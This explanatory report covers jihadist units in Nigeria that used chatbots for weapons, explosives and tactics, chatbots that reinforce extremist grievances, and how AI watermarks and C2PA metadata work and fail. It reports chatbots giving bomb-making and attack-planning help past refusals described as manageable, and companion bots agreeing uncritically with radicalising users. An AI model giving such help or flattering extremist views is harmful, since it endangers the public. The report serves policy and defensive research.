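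The units asked chatbots for help with tasks that included identifying captured equipment, repairing weapons, improving explosives, avoiding surveillance and working out why an attack had failed. When the army dug trenches around its bases, ISWAP fighters remembered seeing motorcycles jump over bridges in a film. They asked a chatbot how to do it, practised, and cleared the trenches in their next attack, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The chatbots refused some requests, especially about weapons and explosives, but the former members described these refusals as manageable.

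### How far to trust the testimony

Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that she conducted the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Press accounts disagree on the dates, and hers is the best authority. Small Wars Journal gives 2023 and 2024, with some interviews in 2025. France 24 dates the latest to mid-2025, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The earlier dates probably come from confusing the interviews with the events they describe. The testimony covers 2023 and 2024, and only one person could describe the use of AI as late as 2025.

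The accounts therefore concern chatbots that are now at least about two years old. AI companies say that their safeguards have improved a great deal since then, and the study did not test whether the units' methods would still work. A November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which Juelich cites, gives some reason to doubt that the problem has gone away. The office's investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their test does not show what terrorists have done, but it involved the systems of late 2026.

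Relying on former members' memories is a bigger problem than the age of the models. A fighter who sent a question up the chain of command may not know whether the answer came from a chatbot, a foreign trainer or an experienced bomb-maker in the next camp. The trainers and the chatbots also arrived at the same time, so former members may credit AI with improvements that the trainers brought. One fighter recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 men died and said the group then learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20, though the losses alone might have taught them that.

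HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that any attack would have been impossible without AI. Juelich instead described a gain in convenience, telling AFP that step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions were new, even for a movement that had long drawn on the internet and experienced commanders.

The testimony that the AI units existed is considerably stronger. Members of both factions described the same arrangement, even though the factions are rivals with separate trainers. Juelich also held 57 interviews with 27 people, about two each, so she could return to points that seemed doubtful. A former commander who remembers poorly what a chatbot said about tactics is still likely to remember whether his faction had a team whose job was to ask it.

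AI companies could check some of this against their logs from 2024, if they still have them, by looking for small sets of accounts that asked about captured weapons, motorcycle repairs and the defences of military bases. A match would show when the chatbot gave the advice and what it said, which a former fighter cannot reliably remember.

### Evidence in the logs and evidence in the group

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to build a bomb, reads the answer and closes the window. The provider may have a record of the whole exchange, but the answer never reaches a closed group. Scanning his WhatsApp messages would find nothing, and a watermark in the answer would be useless because nobody would run the text through a detector. Unless he tells someone, the provider is the only outsider with a chance of noticing him before he acts.

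With propaganda, by contrast, the harm usually shows only in the group, because the request may look harmless in the provider's logs, as with the Belfast posters. A monitoring system that relied only on those logs would therefore do better against bomb-makers than against propagandists, while one that relied on reports from group members would do better against propagandists.

Juelich told AFP that some of the Boko Haram units' requests, such as the one about jumping a motorcycle over a trench, were not necessarily nefarious, but she blames the safeguards for letting through requests about explosives. A provider would have a better chance of recognising a unit from all its questions together than from any single one. Even then, the fighters who needed the answers would not appear in the logs, because they had no accounts. If the advice reached them by word of mouth, no messaging service would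 have a copy of it either.

Chatbots might in some cases make plotters easier to watch. In DW's article, the terrorism researcher Rueben Dass compares them with "virtual planners", the human operatives who used to coach attackers from abroad. A planner and an attacker could talk on an end-to-end encrypted app, but the company that runs a commercial chatbot can read what an attacker asks it. This helps only if the company notices the conversation. Using a chatbot also removes a risk attackers faced with human planners, who might be informers or already under surveillance.

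Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, sees the same division of knowledge on a larger scale. AI companies may detect suspicious users, intelligence agencies may have classified reports, and researchers like Juelich hear from former members, but nobody can combine the three. She told the Washington Examiner that she wants a "fusion center" where officials with security clearance and company representatives could share what they know. Such a centre might have linked a description of a Boko Haram unit's training session to the accounts that its participants opened. It would have helped less with the Las Vegas bomber if no agency had a reason to ask about him, which seems likely because he acted alone.

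### The chatbot conversation as a closed setting

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had earlier used the app Replika to create an AI companion, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. MEMRI's report cites him as an example of how conversations with a chatbot may feed delusional beliefs. His case raises the possibility that a chatbot can help someone form a violent intention as well as carry it out.

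In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, a report for ISD, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) argue that a private conversation with a chatbot is itself a closed setting. On social media, somebody may object to a hateful post. In a one-to-one chat, the chatbot tends to agree with the user, so a grievance can harden over weeks without being contradicted. Groups of people may differ less from chatbots in this respect than the authors assume, since hardly anyone challenged misinformation in the WhatsApp chats that Garimella's team collected. But a group member can still leave the group, report it or tell a parent about it. A chatbot conversation has no other members who might do so, and usually only the user and the provider can read it.

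Dukić and colleagues tested how ten chatbots, some general-purpose and some companions, behave in such conversations. Their prompts covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and simulated three phases for each subject: a user meeting extremist ideas for the first time, a user who already held them, and a user moving towards harmful action. They coded about 1,800 responses for how the chatbot reacted, how risky the response was on a scale from one to five, and what type of harm it might cause.

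Most of the high-risk responses came from Arya, the chatbot of the far-right platform Gab, which gave 162 of them in 180 responses. The rate among mainstream systems was about one in 30. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones because they more often offered sympathy without criticism. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a model's design probably matters more than what the user writes. An extremist who wants agreement can choose a chatbot whose makers are willing to provide it, and a mainstream provider would then have no record of the conversation.

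The mainstream results are less alarming. The average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end, still near the bottom of the scale. However, the systems did not become noticeably more careful as the simulated user approached violence, and once a system had settled into one way of responding, it tended to continue. Claude was the only one that consistently calmed conversations down while recognising signs of radicalisation.

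Harmful responses usually endorsed a conspiracy theory and seldom called for violence. A provider's classifier checking each message separately for attack planning would not flag most of these, even if the conversation as a whole was strengthening a user's belief that some group was plotting against him. Dukić and colleagues therefore want companies to test longer conversations and develop measures between refusing a request and closing an account.

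Their study measured what chatbots say to researchers playing a part. It did not follow real users, so it cannot show that anyone became more extreme, or that a score of 2.1 means more harm than one of 1.6. GNET questioned the evidence behind an earlier warning about chatbots radicalising people, made by Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government. Chail's case cannot show whether a chatbot radicalised him, since a man who is already planning to kill the Queen may seek out a companion that approves. Finding out whether a chatbot changed a user's views or only approved of them would take conversations from before and after the views changed, and usually only the provider has those.

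## Watermarks hidden in text, images and sound

A watermark is part of the output itself, unlike the record of the conversation, which stays with the provider. Anyone with a copy of the output and the right detector can check which company's model produced it, even if the copy has passed through several encrypted groups.

### Counting favoured words

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a sentence about cold weather could continue with "overcast" or "grey", and the reader would not mind which. Most texts contain many such choices, and a text watermark uses a secret key to influence them.

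Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a simple way to do this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). For each new token, the program takes three steps:

1. It combines the secret key with the previous token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the whole vocabulary into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. The same key and the same previous token always give the same split.
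3. The program adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, and the model then draws its next token as usual.

The bonus affects which token the model picks when several are about equally likely. It has almost no effect when one token is nearly certain. After "Barack", for example, the model will write "Obama" whichever list the name is on.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the split at each position in a text and counts the green tokens. Someone who wrote the text without the key should have used green tokens only about as often as chance predicts, so the detector calculates how far the count is above chance:

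z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is how many of them are green, and *γ* (gamma) is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. Chance alone would give about *γT* green tokens. The bottom of the formula is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the green count normally varies by chance. A *z* of 4 means the count is four standard deviations above what chance predicts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged texts with a *z* above 4, which unmarked text should reach only about three times in 100,000.

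Suppose that half the vocabulary is green (*γ* = 0.5) and that the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 65%. A 200-token text then has 130 green tokens:

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

A 20-token message with the same share has 13:

z = (13 − 10) / √(20 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3 / 2.24 ≈ 1.3

The detector would flag the long text but not the short one. An unmarked 20-token message would have at least 13 green tokens about one time in eight, so a count of 13 doesn't show that a message is watermarked. If 65% of its tokens are green, a text needs about 180 tokens to reach a *z* of 4. A typical chat message is a sentence or two, which is far too short.

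A stronger bonus for green tokens reduces the amount of text needed to detect the watermark. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens out of 200, and at that rate about 45 tokens would be enough. They detected 98.4% of the 200-token texts, but the stronger bonus also distorts the model's word choices more. OpenAI's detector catches only about 80% of 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

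A detector could also pool several short messages from one person. Ten messages with 13 green tokens each give the same total of 130 out of 200. But if the person wrote half of the messages without AI, the expected total falls to 115 and *z* to about 2.1. An investigator who picks only the messages that look artificial might do better, but risks choosing ones that score high by chance.

The formula also treats a text's tokens as more random than they are. If a human writer repeats a slogan whose words happen to be green, every repetition raises the count, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the *z* calculation is an approximation that produces more false positives than the formula predicts.

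Even a false-positive rate of 1% would be a problem for a service that checks everything. If a service checked 100,000 long messages, 1,000 of them from ChatGPT, a detector with OpenAI's rates would find 800 of those and wrongly flag 990 of the other 99,000. More than half of the flags would be wrong, and most of the correct ones would presumably be on harmless text such as recipes and homework.

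### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's Gemini has used a different method, SynthID-Text, since 2024, and Anthropic's Claude now uses a version of it. SynthID-Text draws several candidates for the next token from the model's own probabilities and makes them compete, rather than favouring half the vocabulary.

For the weather sentence, the model might draw "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "windy". The program uses the secret key and the last few tokens to calculate a score for each word. It then pairs the words off, and the word with the higher score in each pair goes through to the next round, where the remaining words get new scores. The model writes the word that wins the final round. More rounds make the watermark stronger. To check a text, the detector recalculates the scores of its words and averages them. The average should be unusually high if the model wrote the text with that key.

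This method improves on the green list because an odd word can win only if the model draws it, which seldom happens. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that SynthID-Text can run in a mode that leaves the probabilities of any single response unchanged, or in one that distorts them a little and gives a stronger signal. Google compared watermarked and ordinary answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and Anthropic reports that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference.

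Like the green list, the tournament works poorly when the model has no real choice of words. If all the candidates are "Obama", "Obama" wins whatever the key. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, detection on computer code was close to chance. An announcement consisting mostly of a time, an address and a list of names would probably be hard to mark for the same reason.

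Some watermarks also make a model's answers to the same question more alike, because they use a fixed key. OpenAI's method, textGrain, tries to fix this. According to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), it limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up, which keeps answers varied but makes detection harder. *TextSeal2* (2026), which presents a competing method, still finds that, of the schemes it compares, textGrain detects the most marked text for a given amount of variety, though it slows generation.

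In closed groups, a text watermark has the advantage of surviving copying and pasting, because it lies in the choice of words. It even survives a screenshot if someone retypes the words exactly. The manifesto that the Pirkkala attacker reportedly wrote with ChatGPT might have been long enough to check for a watermark, but he used ChatGPT in 2025, before OpenAI began marking its text.

### Marks in images

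Images are easier to mark because even a small one has room for a strong signal. A 512 by 512 image has more than 260,000 pixels, and a program can change many of them slightly without anyone noticing.

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for watermarking images, which uses two neural networks. The encoder alters the pixels of a finished image, and the decoder scores how likely an image is to contain the mark. If the score is above a threshold, the system reports a watermark. Engineers set the threshold by running the decoder on images they already know to be marked or unmarked and choosing a value that gives an acceptable false-positive rate. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can mark the output of any image model.

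The mark can also contain a payload, a hidden string of ones and zeros. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, holds 136 bits. The decoder detects the mark and reads the payload separately, so it may detect a damaged mark but misread some of its bits.

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edits, including compression, resizing, cropping, rotation, filters and added text. They set the threshold so that SynthID-O's decoder wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the harshest versions of the edits. The decoder found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each edit was random and 99.72% when every edit was as harsh as the test allowed. The hardest cases combined several edits, and the decoder found 98% of the marks when those edits were at full strength.

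SynthID's competitors did much worse. The best of them, Meta's WAM, detected 83% of its marks after the harshest edits. StegaStamp, an older system, did very well against noise and overlaid text but detected only about 15% of its marks after the harshest geometric edits, such as cropping and rotation. People also noticed its marks more than those of any other system tested. SynthID's developers reported these figures, but the gaps are too large to explain by small differences in how they ran the tests.

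The team made the edits in software and did not report sending the pictures through WhatsApp or Telegram. The results therefore do not directly measure whether the mark survives when one member forwards the picture of the burning station, a second takes a screenshot and a third posts it elsewhere. That route would probably combine compression, resizing, cropping and a strip of the app's interface along the edge. The 98% for combined edits suggests that the mark would usually survive. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) also says that watermarks can survive screenshots better than signed metadata, the record of origin stored with a file, but gives no rate. A simple test would be to send a thousand marked pictures through each app and run the detector on what arrives.

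Watermarking may work less well on simple graphics. Gowal and colleagues found logos, sparse drawings and images with few colours harder to mark without visible damage, and they suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. They tested robustness only on photographs, so their results are more relevant to a fake picture of a burning station than to a flat two-colour poster or sticker, which extremists also share.

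### Sound and video

The same approach works for sound and video, where an encoder makes changes too small to hear or see. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that by May 2026 Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio.

There is less research on these marks than on image marks, and the SynthID-Image test does not show how well a mark in a voice message survives an app's audio compression. A video can also be partly genuine, for example when someone adds an AI voice to real footage or puts three seconds of AI-made fire into a two-minute clip. A detector that gives one answer for the whole file could mislead people about the real part. Gowal and colleagues list such partial marks among the problems that still need work.

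### Which providers mark their output

Providers have had little commercial reason to mark text. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a working text watermark for a couple of years without releasing it (as cited in Willison, 2024). In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30% said they would use it less if OpenAI added watermarks and a competitor did not. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya et al., 2026) argues that providers are unlikely to adopt such measures widely without outside pressure. That pressure began in August 2026, when an EU law requiring machine-readable marks on AI output took effect.

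| Provider | Text | Images | Sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID | SynthID |
| OpenAI | textGrain on eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | SynthID since May 2026 | SynthID on supported audio since July 2026 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | Signed metadata, no watermark | None announced |

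Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that OpenAI watermarks text only for eligible users in the European Union. This limit matters for closed groups because their members may live anywhere. If a member in Canada or Nigeria pastes in an answer from ChatGPT, the text will normally have no watermark. Anthropic applies its watermark everywhere because it did not have a reliable way to limit it to one region.

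Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that now mark their text, including older ones updated since August. Certain developer settings can make the mark unreliable for six of them. Text that a model wrote before its update remains unmarked, so the detector cannot identify it in old messages.

Image watermarking is moving toward a shared system. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao as partners whose output its detector can recognise, with Apple to follow. However, many independently trained models do not watermark their output.

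### Who runs the detector

In a closed group, a member, the app on a member's phone or the messaging service could run the detector.

A member who doubts the picture of the burning station can save it and upload it to a checking tool. Google has opened its SynthID Detector to everyone for images, video and sound, and has added checks to Gemini, Search and Chrome. OpenAI has a page where anyone can upload an image, an audio file or a PDF. This works just as well in an encrypted group, since the member already has the picture, but it gives Google or OpenAI a copy of a file the other members may have considered private.

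Checking also depends on the member being suspicious and willing to make the effort. Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel* reports more than 50 million checks in the Gemini app, against over 100 billion marked images and videos. That is about one check for every 2,000 marked items, and some checks must have been of unmarked files. Checking would make even less difference in a group of Islamic State supporters, who may already know that a video is AI-made and like it anyway.

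Gemini's answer can also be less reliable than it seems. Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for the watermark and also uses its own reasoning. A detected watermark is strong evidence, but a chatbot's opinion on whether a picture looks artificial is much weaker, as the Belfast recording showed. A worried group member in a hurry may not notice which one Gemini has given.

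Ordinary group members usually can't check text for a watermark themselves. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* likewise describes giving researchers access first. A member could send a suspicious text to a fact-checker, who would need access to the right detector and a long enough passage.

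Alternatively, the messaging app could check each file on the phone after decrypting it and show the user a label such as "made with Google AI". Users wouldn't have to suspect a file before it was checked, and the message would stay on the phone. But the app would need a detector for every major watermark, small enough to run on cheap phones, and anyone could take the app apart and study those detectors. If the app also reported the results to anyone else, it would be doing client-side scanning, which raises a much larger privacy dispute.

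The service could instead check every upload on its own servers, which would let it keep the detector secret. Discord could do this, as could Telegram for its ordinary groups, but WhatsApp and Signal cannot. Since July 2026, OpenAI has let companies build its checks into their own systems. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* describes Google's plan for a similar service limited to trusted partners.

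The number of false alarms would also depend on how much a service checks. If a service ran an image detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate on ten million unmarked pictures a day, it would wrongly label 10,000 of them as watermarked. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss some damaged marks. A wrong label is a nuisance if the app only shows it to users, but much more serious if it triggers an investigation.

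For most closed groups, then, the best option at present is for a member to check a picture for a watermark. This may be enough to correct a rumour in a neighbourhood chat, but it will seldom expose a propagandist whose audience supports him.

### Public and secret detectors

An attacker trying to remove a watermark can use a public detector to check whether each altered copy still triggers it, and a forger can test a fake watermark before using it. Tech Newsday reports that this was part of Google's reason for not offering a public programming interface, through which an attacker could automate such attempts. A website that accepts one file at a time is a compromise, since its owner can limit how often people use it.

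The risk of watermark removal rises if the detector is on the attacker's computer. Gowal and colleagues say that removal is particularly easy when the encoder or decoder is public. They do not think perfect security is possible, and aim to make attacks require too many resources to carry out on a large scale when both are kept secret.

Secrecy limits who can benefit, though, and prevents outsiders from checking how well a watermark works. In *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Desyatirikov tried to find out whether Claude's text had a watermark without having the key. A published test detected nothing in ten configurations of a Claude model that Anthropic said was marked. He then designed a better test, which found a clear effect in the marked model but not in two related models that were presumably unmarked. However, the marked model had refused 44% of the requests, in a pattern that broke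 the rules he had set in advance, so he called the result inconclusive.

Anthropic later watermarked the two related models too, and one of them began to show a shift of the same size. That makes a watermark the likely explanation. But an open-weight model with no watermark had also shown a shift that large, so even a careful outsider could not be sure.

Providers could let independent auditors test the real detector privately and publish its error rates. This would tell attackers little while giving courts and journalists a reason to trust or doubt a result. Nemecek and colleagues call for such audits and for matched samples of text with and without the watermark.

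### Editing, removal and forgery

People edit what they share, often without meaning to hide anything. According to OpenAI figures reported by Rijo, detection fell from about 80% to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

Changing a quarter of the words can weaken detection so much because the detector checks each word together with the words before it. The standard test version of SynthID-Text, for example, uses the previous four tokens. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, the chance that a given token and all four before it stay the same is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%. The rest of the text then gives the detector almost no evidence of the watermark.

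Watermarks can withstand more editing in longer texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that the strictest version of their watermark would remain detectable in a 1,000-token text after someone changed 200 tokens. A watermark might therefore survive light editing in a long manifesto, but probably not in a 200-token post.

Paraphrase and translation weaken text marks further. Islamic State's supporters and far-right activists both work across languages, so ordinary sharing could weaken the marks in their material. If they use Claude to translate a text, the translation gets Claude's mark, even if a person or another company's model wrote the original. The mark would correctly show that Claude had processed the text, but it would mislead anyone who took it as proof that Claude wrote the original.

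Deliberate removal is harder to measure, because success depends on how much the attacker knows and how much damage to the output they will accept. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a program advertised as removing Claude's watermark had collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub, but Nemecek and colleagues found no published evidence that it worked.

An attacker may also try to forge a provider's mark on an image its model never made, either to embarrass the provider or to discredit a genuine picture. In the Southampton riots, authentic police footage was central to the anger. If someone had put a false AI mark on a frame from it, officials and activists might have argued for days about whether it was real. A real mark can cause the same confusion because the detectors respond to images that AI has edited as well as to ones it has created. The mark does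 not show whether AI created the whole scene or only brightened the sky.

Separate keys make detection harder, because the holder of Claude's key can test for text from Claude but not from Gemini or ChatGPT. An investigator with an unknown text would have to test for one provider after another, and each test adds a chance of error. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, nearly one unmarked text in ten would trigger at least one of them.

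A negative result is weaker still. When OpenAI's tool finds no signal, it draws no conclusion about whether OpenAI's models made the file.

### Marks that identify an account

The marks described so far can link an output to a company but not to a person. A provider could also include an account or session number in the mark.

An image watermark has room for an account number, since 30 bits can number a billion accounts and SynthID-O holds 136. Reading every bit correctly is harder. After the harshest edits in Gowal and colleagues' test, the decoder read 98% of the bits correctly, which leaves an average of two to three errors per payload. After harsh combinations of edits, the average was about 14. One wrong digit in an account number could identify the wrong person, so the provider would have to use many of the spare bits for error correction and refuse to name anyone when the result was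 unclear.

With text, a provider could give each customer a separate key. Nemecek and colleagues point out that it could identify the source by checking which key matched, without adding anything to the text. But a provider with a million customers would have to try a million keys. At a *z* threshold of 4, each key has about three chances in 100,000 of matching by luck, so any long text would match about 30 innocent customers. To bring the total risk of a false match back down to three in 100,000, the provider would need a threshold of about 6.5. In the earlier example, where 65% of tokens were green, that would take about 470 tokens instead of 180, and few chat messages are that long.

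Where it worked, an account mark would make tracing much easier. The provider could read the account number from a picture that had passed through six encrypted groups, even if the provider had deleted its own copy. Police would need only one group member to hand over the picture. But the mark would identify only the account used to generate it, which a careful propagandist might have opened under a false name.

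The mark would also be in everyone else's output. Suppose a factory worker asks a chatbot to improve a leaflet about unsafe machines and posts it anonymously in a WhatsApp group. If the text carried a mark tied to her account, her employer might obtain a copy and go to court to make the provider name her, even though nobody had broken WhatsApp's encryption. A government could do the same to a dissident. People writing in a second language might be especially exposed, since they may rely more on AI to write fluently.

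A session number would be less dangerous if the provider deleted the list connecting sessions to accounts after, say, 90 days. Older copies would then identify nobody. But users would have to trust the provider to do this, and a court might order it to keep the list longer.

Anthropic says that its watermark and key contain nothing that could identify a user, organisation or chat. When it announced the system, many users suspected that they did. Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no outside experiment can show who is right, because text marked with one shared key looks the same as text marked with a separate key for each customer. Only an auditor who could inspect how the company assigns its keys could tell.

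Forgery would matter much more with account marks, because a forged mark could direct the police to a particular person. To defend against forgery in general, Gowal and colleagues suggest requiring that an image also match a stored fingerprint of something the provider's model made. But the provider would then have to keep records of its users' images, and avoiding such records is one of the main advantages of putting the account number in the mark.

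## Signed metadata and what messaging apps do to it

Signed metadata is a record of a picture's origin, stored in the same file as the picture. It can describe how someone made the picture in any amount of detail, whereas a watermark has room for a number but not a description. However, metadata is much easier to lose than a watermark.

### A signed record inside the file

The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard's record, called a manifest or "Content Credential", as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI.

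For the picture of the burning station, the provider's software would make a manifest in three steps:

1. It writes the assertions, for example that a trained model created the picture, and which model.
2. It runs the rest of the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns the bytes into a short number, and adds that number to the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the company's private key and attaches a certificate naming the company.

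A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted issuers. Unlike most watermark detection, these checks need no secret key, so a member of an encrypted group could run them without sending the picture to anyone.

OpenAI and Google sign their models' images this way, while Meta AI puts an unsigned label in the file's ordinary metadata, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. Some cameras also sign photographs, starting with a Leica in October 2023. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026) reports that viewers now treat a signature as trusted only if the product that made it has passed C2PA's conformance programme.

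A picture with a valid manifest can still mislead. C2PA (2025) explains that its credentials don't indicate whether the recorded history is true. An old photograph passed off as last night's attack could carry a valid manifest from the camera.

### Why re-encoding breaks the tie

Unlike a perceptual hash, the hash in a manifest does not tolerate small changes. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) explains that changing a single bit of the content produces a different hash, so the manifest no longer matches. Recompressing a picture changes far more than one bit, even if nobody can see the difference.

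Most software doesn't copy the manifest into the new file anyway. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) ran signed videos from four AI companies through FFmpeg, a widely used free video tool. Every re-encoding removed the manifests, and so did every remux, which repackages a video without changing its pictures or sound. The metadata tags that China requires on AI content also disappeared unless the testers told FFmpeg to copy them.

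Even AI companies' own services may drop manifests. In the forum thread *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user reports that an OpenAI picture passed OpenAI's public check but seemed to lose its manifest when uploaded to ChatGPT.

### Photos and files in four apps

What a messaging app does to a manifest depends mainly on whether the sender attaches the picture as a photo or as a file.

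| App | Manifest in a picture sent as a photo | Manifest in a picture sent as a file |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Lost | Kept |
| Telegram | Lost | Kept |
| Signal | Lost | Probably kept |
| Discord | Unclear | Unclear, but a zip archive should protect it |

The best recent evidence comes from *Forensic Value of Exif Data* (Soni, 2025). Soni sent pictures through WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal and other apps, then checked the Exif data and file hashes of the pictures that arrived. Exif data are the unsigned notes on time, place and device that a camera stores in a photograph. Photo modes compressed the pictures and removed the metadata, while document modes preserved every Exif field and left the hash unchanged.

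Soni's results also apply to C2PA manifests, although Soni did not test them. An unchanged hash means that every byte arrived intact, including any manifest. A compressed photo would fail the manifest's hash check even if the app kept the manifest.

Older tests gave similar results for photos. *A Classification Engine for Image Ballistics of Social Data* (2016) listed Telegram and WhatsApp among the platforms that always recompress images. Paul (2021) found that Signal had shrunk a 3.9-megabyte picture to 0.8 megabytes without notifying him. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020), a guide for human rights investigators, showed that WhatsApp stripped most metadata from gallery photos but preserved it in documents.

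The evidence on Discord is much weaker. According to a post quoted in *Does discord remove metadata from images?*, the company wrote in 2018 that it removed "some data", mostly location. Users in a later thread on Discord's support site, *Image metadata getting removed*, complain that an update had begun stripping all text metadata. Members of AI art communities had relied on that text because image generators such as Stable Diffusion store the user's prompt in it. A C2PA manifest sits in a different part of the file, so it is unclear whether the update removed that too. Someone could settle this in an afternoon by uploading a few signed pictures and downloading them again.

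Most people send pictures as photos rather than files, so the picture of the burning station would probably lose its manifest the first time somebody posted it on WhatsApp. People who want to preserve evidence are the most likely to send files. A manifest that survives in a closed group is therefore more likely to support an honest photographer than to expose a propagandist. A propagandist who sends posters as files to keep them sharp in print may be an exception.

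Even with end-to-end encryption, an app could avoid this loss by reading the manifest on the sender's phone before compressing the picture, then putting a label inside the encrypted message. Google Messages may do something similar. PhoneArena reported that code in a June 2026 version prepares the app to read C2PA credentials and flag AI pictures in chats.

### How rare manifests are on news sites

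Pictures on news publishers' websites seldom have manifests either. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 6,845 images in its crawl of 1 July 2026 had one, or 0.22%. The crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each publisher and checks the main picture in each, according to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026). The crawl did not cover messaging apps or social networks.

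Thirteen of the 15 manifests were valid, one no longer matched its picture, and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of them, and four of the 15 pictures were on IPTC's own site. By 1 November the share had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images, or about 40, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026).

The crawler usually can't determine whether a publisher removed a manifest or the picture never had one. A member who treated every picture without a manifest as suspicious would suspect almost every picture, including most genuine news photographs.

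Services that receive an intact manifest may also fail to read it. IPTC describes a March 2026 audit by the publication Indicator in which Pinterest recognised OpenAI's manifests but not Google's, because the two companies used different versions of the standard.

### Finding a lost manifest again

A provider can keep a copy of each manifest in a database and hide the copy's reference number in the picture as a watermark. If an app strips the manifest, anyone who can read the watermark can use the number to look up the stored copy. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* describes how Adobe's open-source watermark, TrustMark, does this. Adobe and the watermarking company Digimarc have demonstrated a browser extension that reads both companies' watermarks and fetches the right manifest, according to *Digital watermarking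 for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*.

Perceptual hashing can also link a copy of a picture to its original record. The database stores a fingerprint of each picture, and a search finds the closest match to the copy. This requires no hidden mark, but different pictures can have similar fingerprints, and an attacker can deliberately make a picture that matches somebody else's record.

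With either method, a member of the third group could recover the history of the burning station picture from a screenshot. But someone has to maintain the database for as long as copies circulate, and the database's operator may learn from each search which picture a person is checking.

*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), assessed these combinations. It gives the highest confidence to either a valid manifest attached to the file or a watermark that leads to a valid stored manifest, provided in both cases that the signing happened in a secure environment. An offline camera qualifies only if it has secure hardware to protect the signing.

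Young and colleagues do not consider fingerprints good enough for high-confidence results, and they expect them to be expensive at scale. They would reserve fingerprints for investigators examining important cases by hand. They also want public checking tools to consider showing only high-confidence results, because attackers can exploit weaker signals to make a real picture look artificial or the reverse.

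Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has a reason to favour manifests, but the standard it recommends is strict. Almost no image sent as a photo in a closed group would meet it without a watermark that leads to a stored manifest. A public tool that followed this advice would usually show a worried group member nothing. That is less helpful than a tentative answer, but probably safer in a group where people are already angry.

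### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Whoever signs a manifest can leave things out. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with an open-weight model and gave them an invisible watermark. They then signed the pictures with manifests that described an edit in a photo editor and did not mention AI. The manifests were valid, while the watermark detector correctly identified the pictures as AI-made. The researchers did not have to forge a signature, because the C2PA standard does not require signers to disclose that a picture came from a model.

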